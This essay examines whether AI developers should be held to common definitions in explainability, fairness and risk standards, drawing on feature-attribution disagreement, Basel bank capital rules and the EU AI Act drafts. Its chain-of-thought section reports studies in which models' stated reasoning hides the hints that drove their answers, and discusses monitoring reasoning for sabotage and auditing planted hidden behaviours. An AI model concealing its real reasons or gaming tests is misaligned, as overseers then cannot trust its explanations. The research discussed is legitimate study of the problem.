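### Why explanation methods disagree

For programs that work with tables of data, developers often use *feature attribution*, which gives each feature of an application, such as experience or education, a number for how much it contributed to the result. Two of the best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the output responds and fits a simple model to those responses. SHAP calculates how much each feature adds to the prediction, averaged over different combinations of the other features.

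Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, showed how often explanation methods conflict. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the features in nearly the same order. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing.

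Conflicting explanations can both be correct. Suppose the hiring tool gives 5 points for each year of experience and 20 for a certificate, and an applicant has four years and a certificate, for a score of 40. Compared with a blank application, his experience added 20 points and his certificate another 20. But the average applicant has seven years of experience, and half of all applicants have the certificate, so the average score is 45. Compared with that average, his experience lowered his score by 15 points and his certificate raised it by 10. He could learn that his experience helped him or that it was his main weakness, depending on which comparison was used, and he may not know which one it was.

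Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, identify five choices behind feature-attribution methods, including the point of comparison and what it means for a feature to be absent. They argue that every method makes assumptions, and that asking which explanation is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no such method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties.

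Smaller decisions about data and models can also change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers replaced the exact values of one feature with bands, as when a form records "30 to 39" instead of an age. In up to 94% of cases, the SHAP values changed considerably while the predicted class stayed the same. The change affected the size of the contributions more than which feature came first, so stating the main reason would be safer than giving an exact percentage. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP can give different explanations for two models that make the same prediction.

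### Does a language model's stated reasoning reflect what drives its answer?

Language models seem to offer a simpler kind of explanation because they can write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Many researchers treat this text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

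A model's written reasoning is a *faithful* explanation if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges this.

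In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran such a test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and several kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search also found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. An auditor who can read the reasoning might therefore learn much more than a user who sees only the answer.

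Even these figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful. This rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models judged the cases without a matching keyword. The figure was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models according to the keyword search and panel, but seventh according to Claude.

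The keyword search and Claude disagreed most about hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where their faithfulness rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. In a typical case, a model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the professor, while Claude counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible and had no human judgements to compare them with.

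*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) questions the hint test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints, such as when a model gave the same answer to two logically opposed questions and justified it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

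In other tests, testers alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. They can cut the text short, insert a mistake, replace it with meaningless symbols or reword it (in which case the answer should stay the same). Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to do better on one test at a time. Training on one of these four tests improved the result on another in 45 of 72 combinations with one set of questions and 51 of 72 with a second. The tests are therefore related, but not closely enough to treat as interchangeable. Training on a different kind of test, which removes knowledge from the model itself, improved results on other tests more reliably.

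A more practical approach is to ask whether an explanation helps someone to predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted the answers for similar patients, with and without the first model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

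gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25% of the possible improvement. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and their explanations were more useful than those from other models that gave the same answer. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, explaining that it should not intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so the percentages may be out of date.

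Tools that read a model's internal activity don't yet clearly solve this problem. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. The model Gemma misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading variables. They then asked an AI agent to predict the effect of such edits. The agent did no better with three tools that read the models' internal activity than it did by reading the conversation alone. The same kinds of tools had helped auditors in earlier experiments to find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted. Success with planted behaviours may therefore be weak evidence that a tool will explain naturally occurring ones.

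Stated reasoning can still be useful. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that the reasoning may contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR compares the text to a scratchpad, which may reveal a good deal when a model needs it to work through a difficult task. That could be enough for an engineer watching for sabotage, but it would not be enough for a rejected applicant, whose case may be simple enough for the model to decide without writing down what mattered.

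### What a standard could still fix

A standard can stop a developer from quietly picking the measure that suits it, even though it can't make the conflicting measures agree. It could start by specifying who chooses the measure. For a hiring tool, a regulator, a standards committee for the sector or the employer might choose after talking to the people affected. Bell and colleagues consider such conversations necessary. The developer is a poor candidate to choose alone, because it knows which measures its tool passes.

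The standard could also require developers to explain in writing why they chose a measure. They should state which mistake the measure is meant to limit, whom that mistake harms, and which law applies. For example, an applicant or a court can examine the reason "We chose equal true positive rates because qualified applicants lose most from a wrong rejection." Developers should also give reasons for the size of any permitted gap between groups and for measuring it as a difference or a ratio.

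Disclosure about the measures not chosen could be quite short. All four definitions of fairness use the same four counts, so readers could calculate every measure themselves if the developer published these counts for each group. However, employers seldom find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so the true positive rate, unlike selection rates, relies on an estimate of who was qualified. A bias standard could require the developer to state where that estimate came from and how the results change if it is wrong.

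For feature attribution, the equivalent is for developers to disclose the method, the point of comparison and how they coded the features. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of this kind for researchers. For stated reasoning, Young recommends fully describing the classifier and any prompt it uses, applying at least two classifiers to the same data, and reporting the range of results. Running Claude on all 10,276 cases in Young's study cost $48.99, so expense would be a weak reason for a developer to report results from only one classifier.

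## Should developers be held to common definitions?

If a maker of hiring tools publishes its counts and its reasons, readers can see which definition of fairness it chose, but the maker still makes the choice. Supporters of common definitions want every maker of these tools to measure the same thing, and their most familiar argument is that this would make results comparable. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that without a standard, each developer has to invent its own proof that a system is good enough, and assessors can hardly compare one proof with another.

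Because AI has few common definitions so far, there is little direct evidence of how much they help. Banking offers a useful comparison because in 2007 regulators began letting large banks use their own measures of loan risk.

### Thirty-two banks, the same borrowers

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is mainly its shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital. Regulators multiply each loan by a percentage called a risk weight, add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets, and calculate

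capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has €5 million of capital and has lent €100 million. With a risk weight of 50%, the loans count as €50 million and the bank's capital ratio is 10%. If the bank's own model lowers the weight to 40%, the ratio rises to 12.5%, although its loans and capital haven't changed.

Under the traditional method, the rules set the weights for broad classes of loan. Basel II, an international agreement, also let banks use their own models if supervisors approved them. These models estimate, for example, the probability that a borrower will default within a year and the share of the loan that the bank would then lose.

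The Basel Committee, the international group of supervisors and central banks that writes these rules, later checked how closely the models agreed. For its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 large banking groups from 13 jurisdictions reported their risk estimates for a common set of governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the loss after a default was 25 to 35 percentage points wide.

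The Committee then calculated how much such differences could change a reported capital ratio of 10%. If each bank had used the group's median risk weights instead of its own, 22 of the 32 ratios would have stayed within one percentage point of 10%, but one would have fallen to 7.8% and another would have risen to 11.8%. Two banks that both reported 10% could therefore have been four percentage points apart on a common measure.

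These figures are rough because the Committee assumed that each bank's estimates for the sample were typical of its other lending to governments, banks and companies. Nobody knows the true risk, so the Committee could not say whose estimates were right. It also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' actual risk weights for credit reflected real differences in what they had lent. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) was more critical of the rest, finding that some estimates in banks' models lacked empirical support and that some banks had used data about one class of assets to justify estimates for an unrelated class.

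The banks' experience supports the comparability argument, but it also suggests that common definitions are not enough. Banks estimating roughly the same quantities under the same agreement still got different answers because their methods and data differed. AI companies that agreed only on the definition of a dangerous capability could expect similar differences. The problem may be worse in AI, since the banks at least agreed on the ranking, whereas a model's worst risk category can change with the definition. The Committee thought that a shortage of data might be one reason for the differences, particularly for borrowers that rarely default. Developers who estimate the chance of a rare AI catastrophe have even less data.

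### When a firm benefits from its own measure

A developer that chooses its own definition can choose one that lets it pass. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) looked for this kind of behaviour in German loan records. Banks moved to the model-based rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. Two banks could therefore estimate the same firm's chance of default in the same year, while only one of the estimates affected how much capital its bank needed.

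The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. For a firm with the median default probability of 0.38%, a difference of that size changes the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if they had used actual default rates instead of their estimates. The banks charged more interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky.

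The banks did not need to falsify any numbers to produce low estimates. A loan's estimated default risk did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new rules. But for loans made in the year after the reform, the models underestimated default rates by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more than for loans made in the year before. The gap was widest where a low estimate reduced required capital the most. Behn and colleagues consider other interpretations, but think the most natural one is that the banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements. An AI developer could likewise drift towards flattering tests through many small choices that each looked reasonable.

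The Basel Committee, in *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017), announced a limit on how far a bank's models could lower its requirements. Under this "output floor", a bank must use at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that the standard method would give. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, explain it with the Committee's own example, assuming a capital requirement of 8%:

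| | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own models | 76 | 6.08 |
| Standard method | 140 | 11.20 |
| Output floor (72.5% of 140) | 101.5 | 8.12 |

The bank needs about a third more capital than it would under its own models, but still less than under the standard method. It must also disclose its figure under the standard method, so outsiders can compare it with other banks. The standard method doesn't have to be more accurate than the bank's models for the floor to work, because even a crude common measure can limit how much a firm gains by using its own.

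A crude measure treats different cases alike, and European banks have complained about this ever since. The Star's *Europe rethinks capital rules after US retreat* (2026) reported in July that the European Commission had promised "clear proposals" to reform the floor. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner responsible, said the floor weighs heavily on European banks because so many of their business customers have no credit rating. Until the end of 2032, EU law lets banks give certain unrated companies a lower risk weight of 65%, but only if the bank's own model puts the chance of default at 0.5% or less. This relief brings back some of the discretion the floor was meant to limit. Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, found that, of the options for reform, making the relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033.

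In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would instead remove the largest banks' own models from most of the calculation of capital requirements, though not for market risk. Arnal and Lannoo argue that the lack of a US floor is therefore a poor precedent for weakening the European one, since a US floor would have little left to limit.

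Behn and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Glaeser and Shleifer that coarse rules can work better than sophisticated ones that are hard to enforce. This argument is a good reason to want at least some tests that AI developers did not choose, because developers know far more about their models than regulators do.

### What auditors, courts and small firms would gain

Without a standard, an auditor has to judge the developer's method before judging the result. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool reports a ratio of 0.90 from the first screen. An auditor may object that the interview stage matters more, but the maker can dismiss that as an opinion. With a common definition, the auditor can repeat the count and check whether the maker followed the rules. Bisconti and Galisai describe how the wording of each sentence in European standards makes this check possible. "Shall" marks a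 requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so both sides know which parts the auditor can enforce.

The Ada Lovelace Institute expects standards to be as important to regulators, certifiers and judges as to the companies that deploy AI. But a company could follow a poor standard and then use it as a defence in court. In response, the institute points to medicine, where standards are only one part of the system. Courts hear expert witnesses on what a reasonable doctor would have done, and a doctor who followed the standard can still be liable. Regulators also assess new drugs before doctors can use them. AI has fewer of these safeguards in most places, so a weak AI standard could do more harm than a weak medical one.

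The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that international standards lower barriers to entry by giving small companies a ready-made way to reassure customers and comply with the law. It also wants governments to refer to standards written by industry instead of writing their own technical requirements, so its support for common definitions depends on who writes them.

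German banking supports part of this argument, since it shows that rewarding firms for designing their own measures can favour those with the money to do so. Getting a model approved was so expensive that only the largest banks did it, and they then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that stayed with the standard method.

Even with a common test, a small firm has to buy the standard, understand it and run the test. The ICC acknowledges that many organisations lack the expertise to adopt AI standards and that overlapping standards raise costs. It suggests that practical guides and open-source tools would help. For example, a standard for hiring tools that came with working code would save a ten-person firm much more than one that described the calculation in prose.

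### Is the science good enough?

Bisconti and Galisai support AI standards, but they give one of the fullest accounts of why AI is technically hard to standardise. A standard needs a method that independent laboratories can apply with consistent results. Many AI models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Developers can suppress this variation by fixing the random settings, hardware and software versions, but the public product seldom runs under those conditions. Developers also often rely on poorly documented data collected by other people. Requiring complete control over the data would block legitimate products, but a standard that ignored the data would miss many causes of failure.

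The tests also have problems. According to Bisconti and Galisai, benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching, and a model's score can drop sharply after a small change in the kind of data. Companies also update their models often, so a result from launch day can soon be out of date. An engineer can back up a test of a bridge with a calculation from known physics. For many AI systems, nobody can yet explain the inner workings in a way that engineers would accept as proof of safety, so assessors depend heavily on the tests.

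A premature standard could make a bad test official and give every developer the same blind spot. If the official jailbreak test used only English prompts, every developer could pass it and still be open to attacks in Zulu, a weakness one of them might have found with its own test. The Basel Committee similarly considered some diversity in banks' risk management desirable, because banks that all react the same way can make the financial system less stable.

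Bisconti and Galisai think testers can manage varying outputs if they look for stable measurements rather than identical answers. A laboratory would first measure the model under fixed conditions, then vary those conditions in controlled ways that resemble real use and report how much the result changed. Suppose a model refuses 96% of harmful requests in the first measurement and between 94% and 97% on different hardware, but only 80% when testers reword the requests. A standard could accept the variation between machines and require the developer to investigate the drop after rewording.

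That addresses randomness well but does less for validity, since a test can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. How much this matters depends on the subject. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford paper of June 2025, note that researchers have studied bias extensively in systems that sort people or things into categories. A model that writes text is harder to assess, because there may be no decisions to count, such as offers of interviews or loans. The case for a common definition is therefore much stronger for a tool that selects job applicants than for a chatbot that gives career advice.

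### One definition for every use?

The same error rate can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Bisconti and Galisai give the example that the rate at which a system misses cases it should catch might be acceptable for moderating online content but not for diagnosing patients. Risk also depends on the people using the system. If a model predicts when factory equipment will fail, the risk depends on how operators read its warnings and whether they have learned to ignore it after frequent false alarms. Two factories could therefore use the same model, with the same score, and face quite different risks.

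This is a strong argument against a single definition of "safe AI", but few people need one. One definition can apply to all hiring tools, and another to all tools that help doctors read scans. General-purpose models are harder to cover this way because their developers cannot foresee every use, and a company that builds a medical product with one may know little about how the developer tested the model.

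### Who has the authority to define fairness?

Even with perfect science, somebody would have to decide what counts as fair. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work for competing bodies. They chose interviewees for variety, so the interviews are better for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are. Many interviewees doubted that standards bodies are equipped to settle questions of value. Committee members have to justify their positions on technical grounds, and one interviewee said they tend to discuss proper procedure instead of the ethical question.

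According to Roberts and Ziosi, one international document on bias treats it as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. Under that approach, a hiring tool that accurately predicted the ratings of prejudiced managers might appear unbiased. A common definition may also conflict with national law. One interviewee said it would be illegal in the United Kingdom to deploy a standard based on the American four-fifths rule. The Ada Lovelace Institute finds similar difficulties in the European Commission's request for AI standards, which includes the "representativeness" of data. A statistician, a judge and someone missing from the data might each understand that word differently.

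It is not obvious, though, that developers should choose the definition of fairness instead. Committees may lack the authority to make that choice for a whole society, but a company that sells the tool has even less. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought committees could give technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position. A legislature or regulator could then choose the definition, and a committee could write the instructions for measuring it. Countries with different equality laws would need different versions, which would make international comparisons harder but at least make the political choice visible.

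A related objection is that large companies dominate the committees. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that big technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some interviewees said that multinational companies place experts on several national committees, which matters because each country has one vote at ISO and IEC. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Although 45 countries take part in the international committee on AI, those from the Global South send smaller delegations and often abstain.

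The companies with the most influence on the committees do not always have the most advanced models. Interviewees described OpenAI, for example, as largely absent, because it had no tradition of standards work and little reason to start. Outsiders have little say in the committees, but they usually have even less in a company's internal tests. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and people from the Global South. They also point to NIST's practice of inviting comments on early drafts, though some civil society groups doubt that comments give them real influence. Wider participation has also slowed the work, because new members reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

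### A test can wear out before the standard is ready

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Europe's standards have also been slow. The EU expected standards for its AI Act by early 2025, but the Commission announced the first listing only in October 2026.

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, shows how much can change in that time. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart. A committee that had started an 18-month standard when Tier 4 came out would have finished in January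 2027, four months too late, and one on the 36-month schedule would have finished in July 2028.

Saturation matters more for some tests than for others. A test for a dangerous ability becomes much less useful once every new model gets nearly full marks, because it can't distinguish a model that has just become dangerous from one that is far more so. If every model gets full marks on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, that may be good news, unless developers have optimised for a test they knew. Some measures don't saturate. If a hiring tool recommends women at 0.73 times the rate for men, that ratio will mean the same thing in twenty years as it does now.

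A standard can also last longer than the questions in a test. It could define the ability being tested and set rules for who may write new questions, how to keep them secret, and when to retire the old ones. The definition "solves research-level problems that it has not seen before" remains a usable starting point after a model has solved every problem in Tier 4. Somebody would still have to write the new questions and check that they were as hard as the old ones.

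ISO and IEC have faster procedures, including one that lets outside organisations submit their own specifications for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow compared with the pace of AI development. They also warn that less scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get what they want.

### Compromises between one definition and free choice

A standard could require common methods and reports without setting a common threshold. For example, it could tell all makers of hiring tools to report each group's selection rate at the interview stage, and leave regulators and customers to decide what ratio between those rates is acceptable. A city might require 0.80, while a cautious employer might insist on 0.90. The committee writing the standard wouldn't have to agree on a threshold, though it would still have to choose the measure. This approach also depends on somebody acting on bad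 results. In 2013 the Basel Committee listed better disclosure and more guidance among its short-term options, and left limits on banks' estimates for later. It adopted the output floor in 2017, so disclosure and guidance evidently hadn't seemed enough. Many buyers of AI have less expertise than a bank's investors and are even less likely to notice a misleading number.

Bisconti and Galisai favour common test methods with thresholds set for each sector. General standards would define families of tests and the evidence that developers must keep, and each sector would add its own requirements. For a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first, these might include a minimum true positive rate for seriously ill patients and a maximum false positive rate for the others. Railway engineers could use the same family of tests with different thresholds. Laboratories could reuse their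 tools and skills across sectors, and people who know each sector would decide which errors are acceptable.

Bisconti and Galisai warn that gaps can appear if the sector authority and the AI authority each assume the other is responsible. Risks that belong to no particular sector are a bigger problem. A general-purpose model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if every hospital and railway uses it safely, so somebody has to set a threshold for the model itself.

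Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work between traditional standards bodies and faster ones. Traditional bodies would handle "trailing-edge" problems, which are well established, mainly with general rules about processes and management. Government AI safety institutes and industry groups would write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems, which are still changing. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test for dangerous biological abilities before release, while a safety institute published the current tests and updated them as models improved. The institute could then drop a saturated benchmark without anyone having to reopen the standard.

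Some of the necessary links exist. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI both have formal liaisons with the international AI committees. But Roberts and Ziosi found that the committees' relations with the safety institutes were weak. The newer bodies also work more closely with AI companies, which helps them keep up but may make them less independent. If several of these bodies write specifications, a developer can choose the one that suits it.

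Roberts and Ziosi also consider replacing the traditional standards bodies, as happened with the internet, where newer organisations succeeded after ISO's efforts largely failed. They reject the idea because the incentives differ. Internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect, but an AI company can sell its model without agreeing with anyone on how to test it for bias. A faster body would therefore probably need a government to require, or at least reward, the use of its tests.

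*Developers could choose their own definitions but have to justify them.* This leaves room for better tests and suits principles on which reasonable people disagree. A reviewer could reject a weak justification, such as a chatbot maker's claim that its product is safe for teenagers because it did well on a test with adults. Under Basel II, supervisors similarly delayed approving a bank's model until they were satisfied with it. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which made the supervisors' job very hard.

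From 2016 to 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed such models. According to Arnal and Lannoo, the review produced more than 5,000 findings and raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or about 12% for the models reviewed. Even so, the banks' results still differed considerably. An AI regulator that relied on justifications alone would need similar expertise and access to do even that well.

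A rule like the output floor could let developers choose their own definitions without relying entirely on the reviewer. A developer could use its own definition if it also reported the result on a common one, and a large gap between the two results could trigger an outside check. For example, the maker of the hiring tool might report that the tool recommends 80% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women, alongside a ratio of 0.73 for all applicants. The maker would then have to show that its estimate of who was qualified could explain the difference. This would be practical for hiring, where the common measure needs only a few counts, but much harder for dangerous capabilities, because the leading companies have not yet agreed on what to measure.

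## What have Europe's standards committees produced?

The European Union's AI Act is the largest attempt so far to have committees turn principles into requirements. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires risk management, human oversight and accuracy, among other things, and leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards. High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so the Act covers the hiring tool. General-purpose models have a separate code of practice.

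### Three years to the first standard

The European Commission sent its first request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the AI Act had become law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) explains that the request listed ten subjects, which followed the Act's requirements. The committees therefore had to write standards on subjects such as risk management and accuracy that each covered every kind of high-risk system, rather than separate standards for hiring tools and exam software.

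The EU expected the standards by early 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. Later in 2025, the Commission sent an amended request and urged the two bodies to deal with the delay.

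In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a fast track, which they called exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before it went to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. If the enquiry goes well, the committee skips the formal vote that normally follows and deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. The first version could therefore be published with a serious gap that a critic pointed out during the enquiry, even if everyone agreed with the critic.

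The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The first, EN 18286 on quality management, was adopted in July and appeared in the Official Journal in October, more than three years after the request. By then Regulation 2026/1744 had postponed the duties the standards support. Those duties now begin in December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

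Sample drafts such as CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), on cybersecurity, and the project pages of national standards bodies show how far the others have got ("prEN" marks a draft):

| Standard | Subject | Latest public stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Listed in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent out for enquiry, May 2026 |
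| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft of 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft of mid-2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft of 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026 |

Work on accuracy and robustness has gone backwards, at least on paper. The two used to share a draft, prEN 18229-2. The page about it from ISS, the Serbian standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework*, records progress in January and May 2026. But a page from DIN, the German standards body, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, says a separate project on accuracy began on 4 August, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. The old number now belongs to transparency, although DIN still shows the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary that is only about transparency. The committee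 can presumably reuse what it had already written. If it had to start again, even ISO's shortest schedule of 18 months would end in February 2028, two months after the duties begin for hiring tools.

Reorganising one standard can also leave another with incorrect references. The May 2026 draft on risk management incorporates requirements from prEN 18229-1, which it calls "Logging, transparency and human oversight". But the published draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Unless the committee corrects the reference, developers who follow the risk standard will look for rules on human oversight in the wrong document.

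### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, sets out a procedure for the "provider", the Act's word for a company that puts a system on the market under its own name. The provider first writes a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and uses it to set criteria. It then identifies what could go wrong in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. For each risk, it estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, compares the result with its criteria, and reduces the risk if necessary. It also has to test the system according to a written plan, judge the risk that remains, and keep collecting information once customers are using the system.

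The draft sets neither a measure nor a threshold. It requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose two companies sell similar hiring tools, each of which recommends women at 0.73 times the rate for men. If one company's lowest acceptable ratio is 0.80 and the other's is 0.70, only the first has to improve its tool, yet both may have followed the procedure.

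The second company would need a reason for choosing 0.70. The draft tells providers to take account of the "state of the art", which it defines as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. One annex discusses the evidence behind a provider's criteria, and another discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights. But both are "informative", meaning they contain advice and no requirements. Good practice may not rule out many choices either, because developers have agreed on so few measures.

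The draft is clearer about whose risks count. It covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and says it is not for managing organisations' own risks. The meaning of "risk" was also one reason ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify as a route to complying with the Act. For example, if a hiring tool unfairly rejects women, an employer that considered only its own risk might buy insurance against lawsuits and leave the tool as it was, so women would still lose the chance of a job.

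The risk draft may not meet the Commission's criteria for harmonised standards. The Commission reviews such standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. Yet the risk draft lets the company set its own limits and includes a clause on staff competence.

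A strict reviewer might object to both. But the Act requires a quality management system, which is largely about how a company works. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes EN 18286, the standard for that requirement, as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. The Commission still listed the standard, so it evidently doesn't apply the product criterion literally. The Commission could also argue that a limit is not arbitrary if the company has to justify it with evidence.

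### Who decides which bias is "unwanted"?

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, also leaves much of the decision to companies. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European work on digital standards, describes the draft's scope on its page *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. The draft covers the assessment and treatment of bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the employer. The description doesn't mention the people whom the tool assesses.

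Suppose the specification says that the hiring tool should treat men and women alike, but doesn't mention age. If the tool marks down applicants over 50, it may have no "unwanted" bias in this sense. The word "including" leaves room for other kinds of bias, and the scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, which could bring in legal limits. An employer can't escape discrimination law by leaving age out of a specification. But a tester would look at the specification first to decide what to test, and so could easily leave age out of the test too.

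The published scope includes requirements for managing bias, but it sets no fairness measure or pass mark. Two earlier international documents don't set these either. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2021), a technical report usually called TR 24027, describes ways to measure bias at every stage from data collection to use. They include demographic parity and equalised odds, which usually can't both be satisfied. A technical report contains no requirements, so developers may choose among the measures.

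The other document, TS 12791, is a technical specification on how to treat unwanted bias. CEN and CENELEC published its European edition, *Information technology* (2024), in November 2024. It covers two kinds of machine learning task, classification (such as sorting applicants into yes and no) and regression (such as giving each applicant a mark out of 100), so it does not cover a chatbot that writes career advice. The specification offers techniques for reducing bias in the hiring tool, but somebody must first decide which bias is unwanted.

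### Accuracy depends on the purpose

The committees have approached accuracy much as they approached bias. The earlier draft on accuracy and robustness offered general requirements for all sectors ("high-level horizontal requirements") and a method for adapting them to particular users, fields and applications. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the new accuracy draft is meant to provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is also not specific to any sector. Neither description mentions a particular measure or a minimum score.

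A general standard would have trouble naming a single test, because the EU AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The provider states that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A hiring tool sold as a way to find every strong candidate needs a different test from one sold as a way to filter out weak candidates, so the provider can influence the result by how it describes the tool's purpose.

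For robustness, the provider would also have to decide which changes in the input matter. Spelling mistakes may be the main worry for a hiring tool, while a system that reads X-rays has to handle images from different machines.

### Should a committee choose the measure at all?

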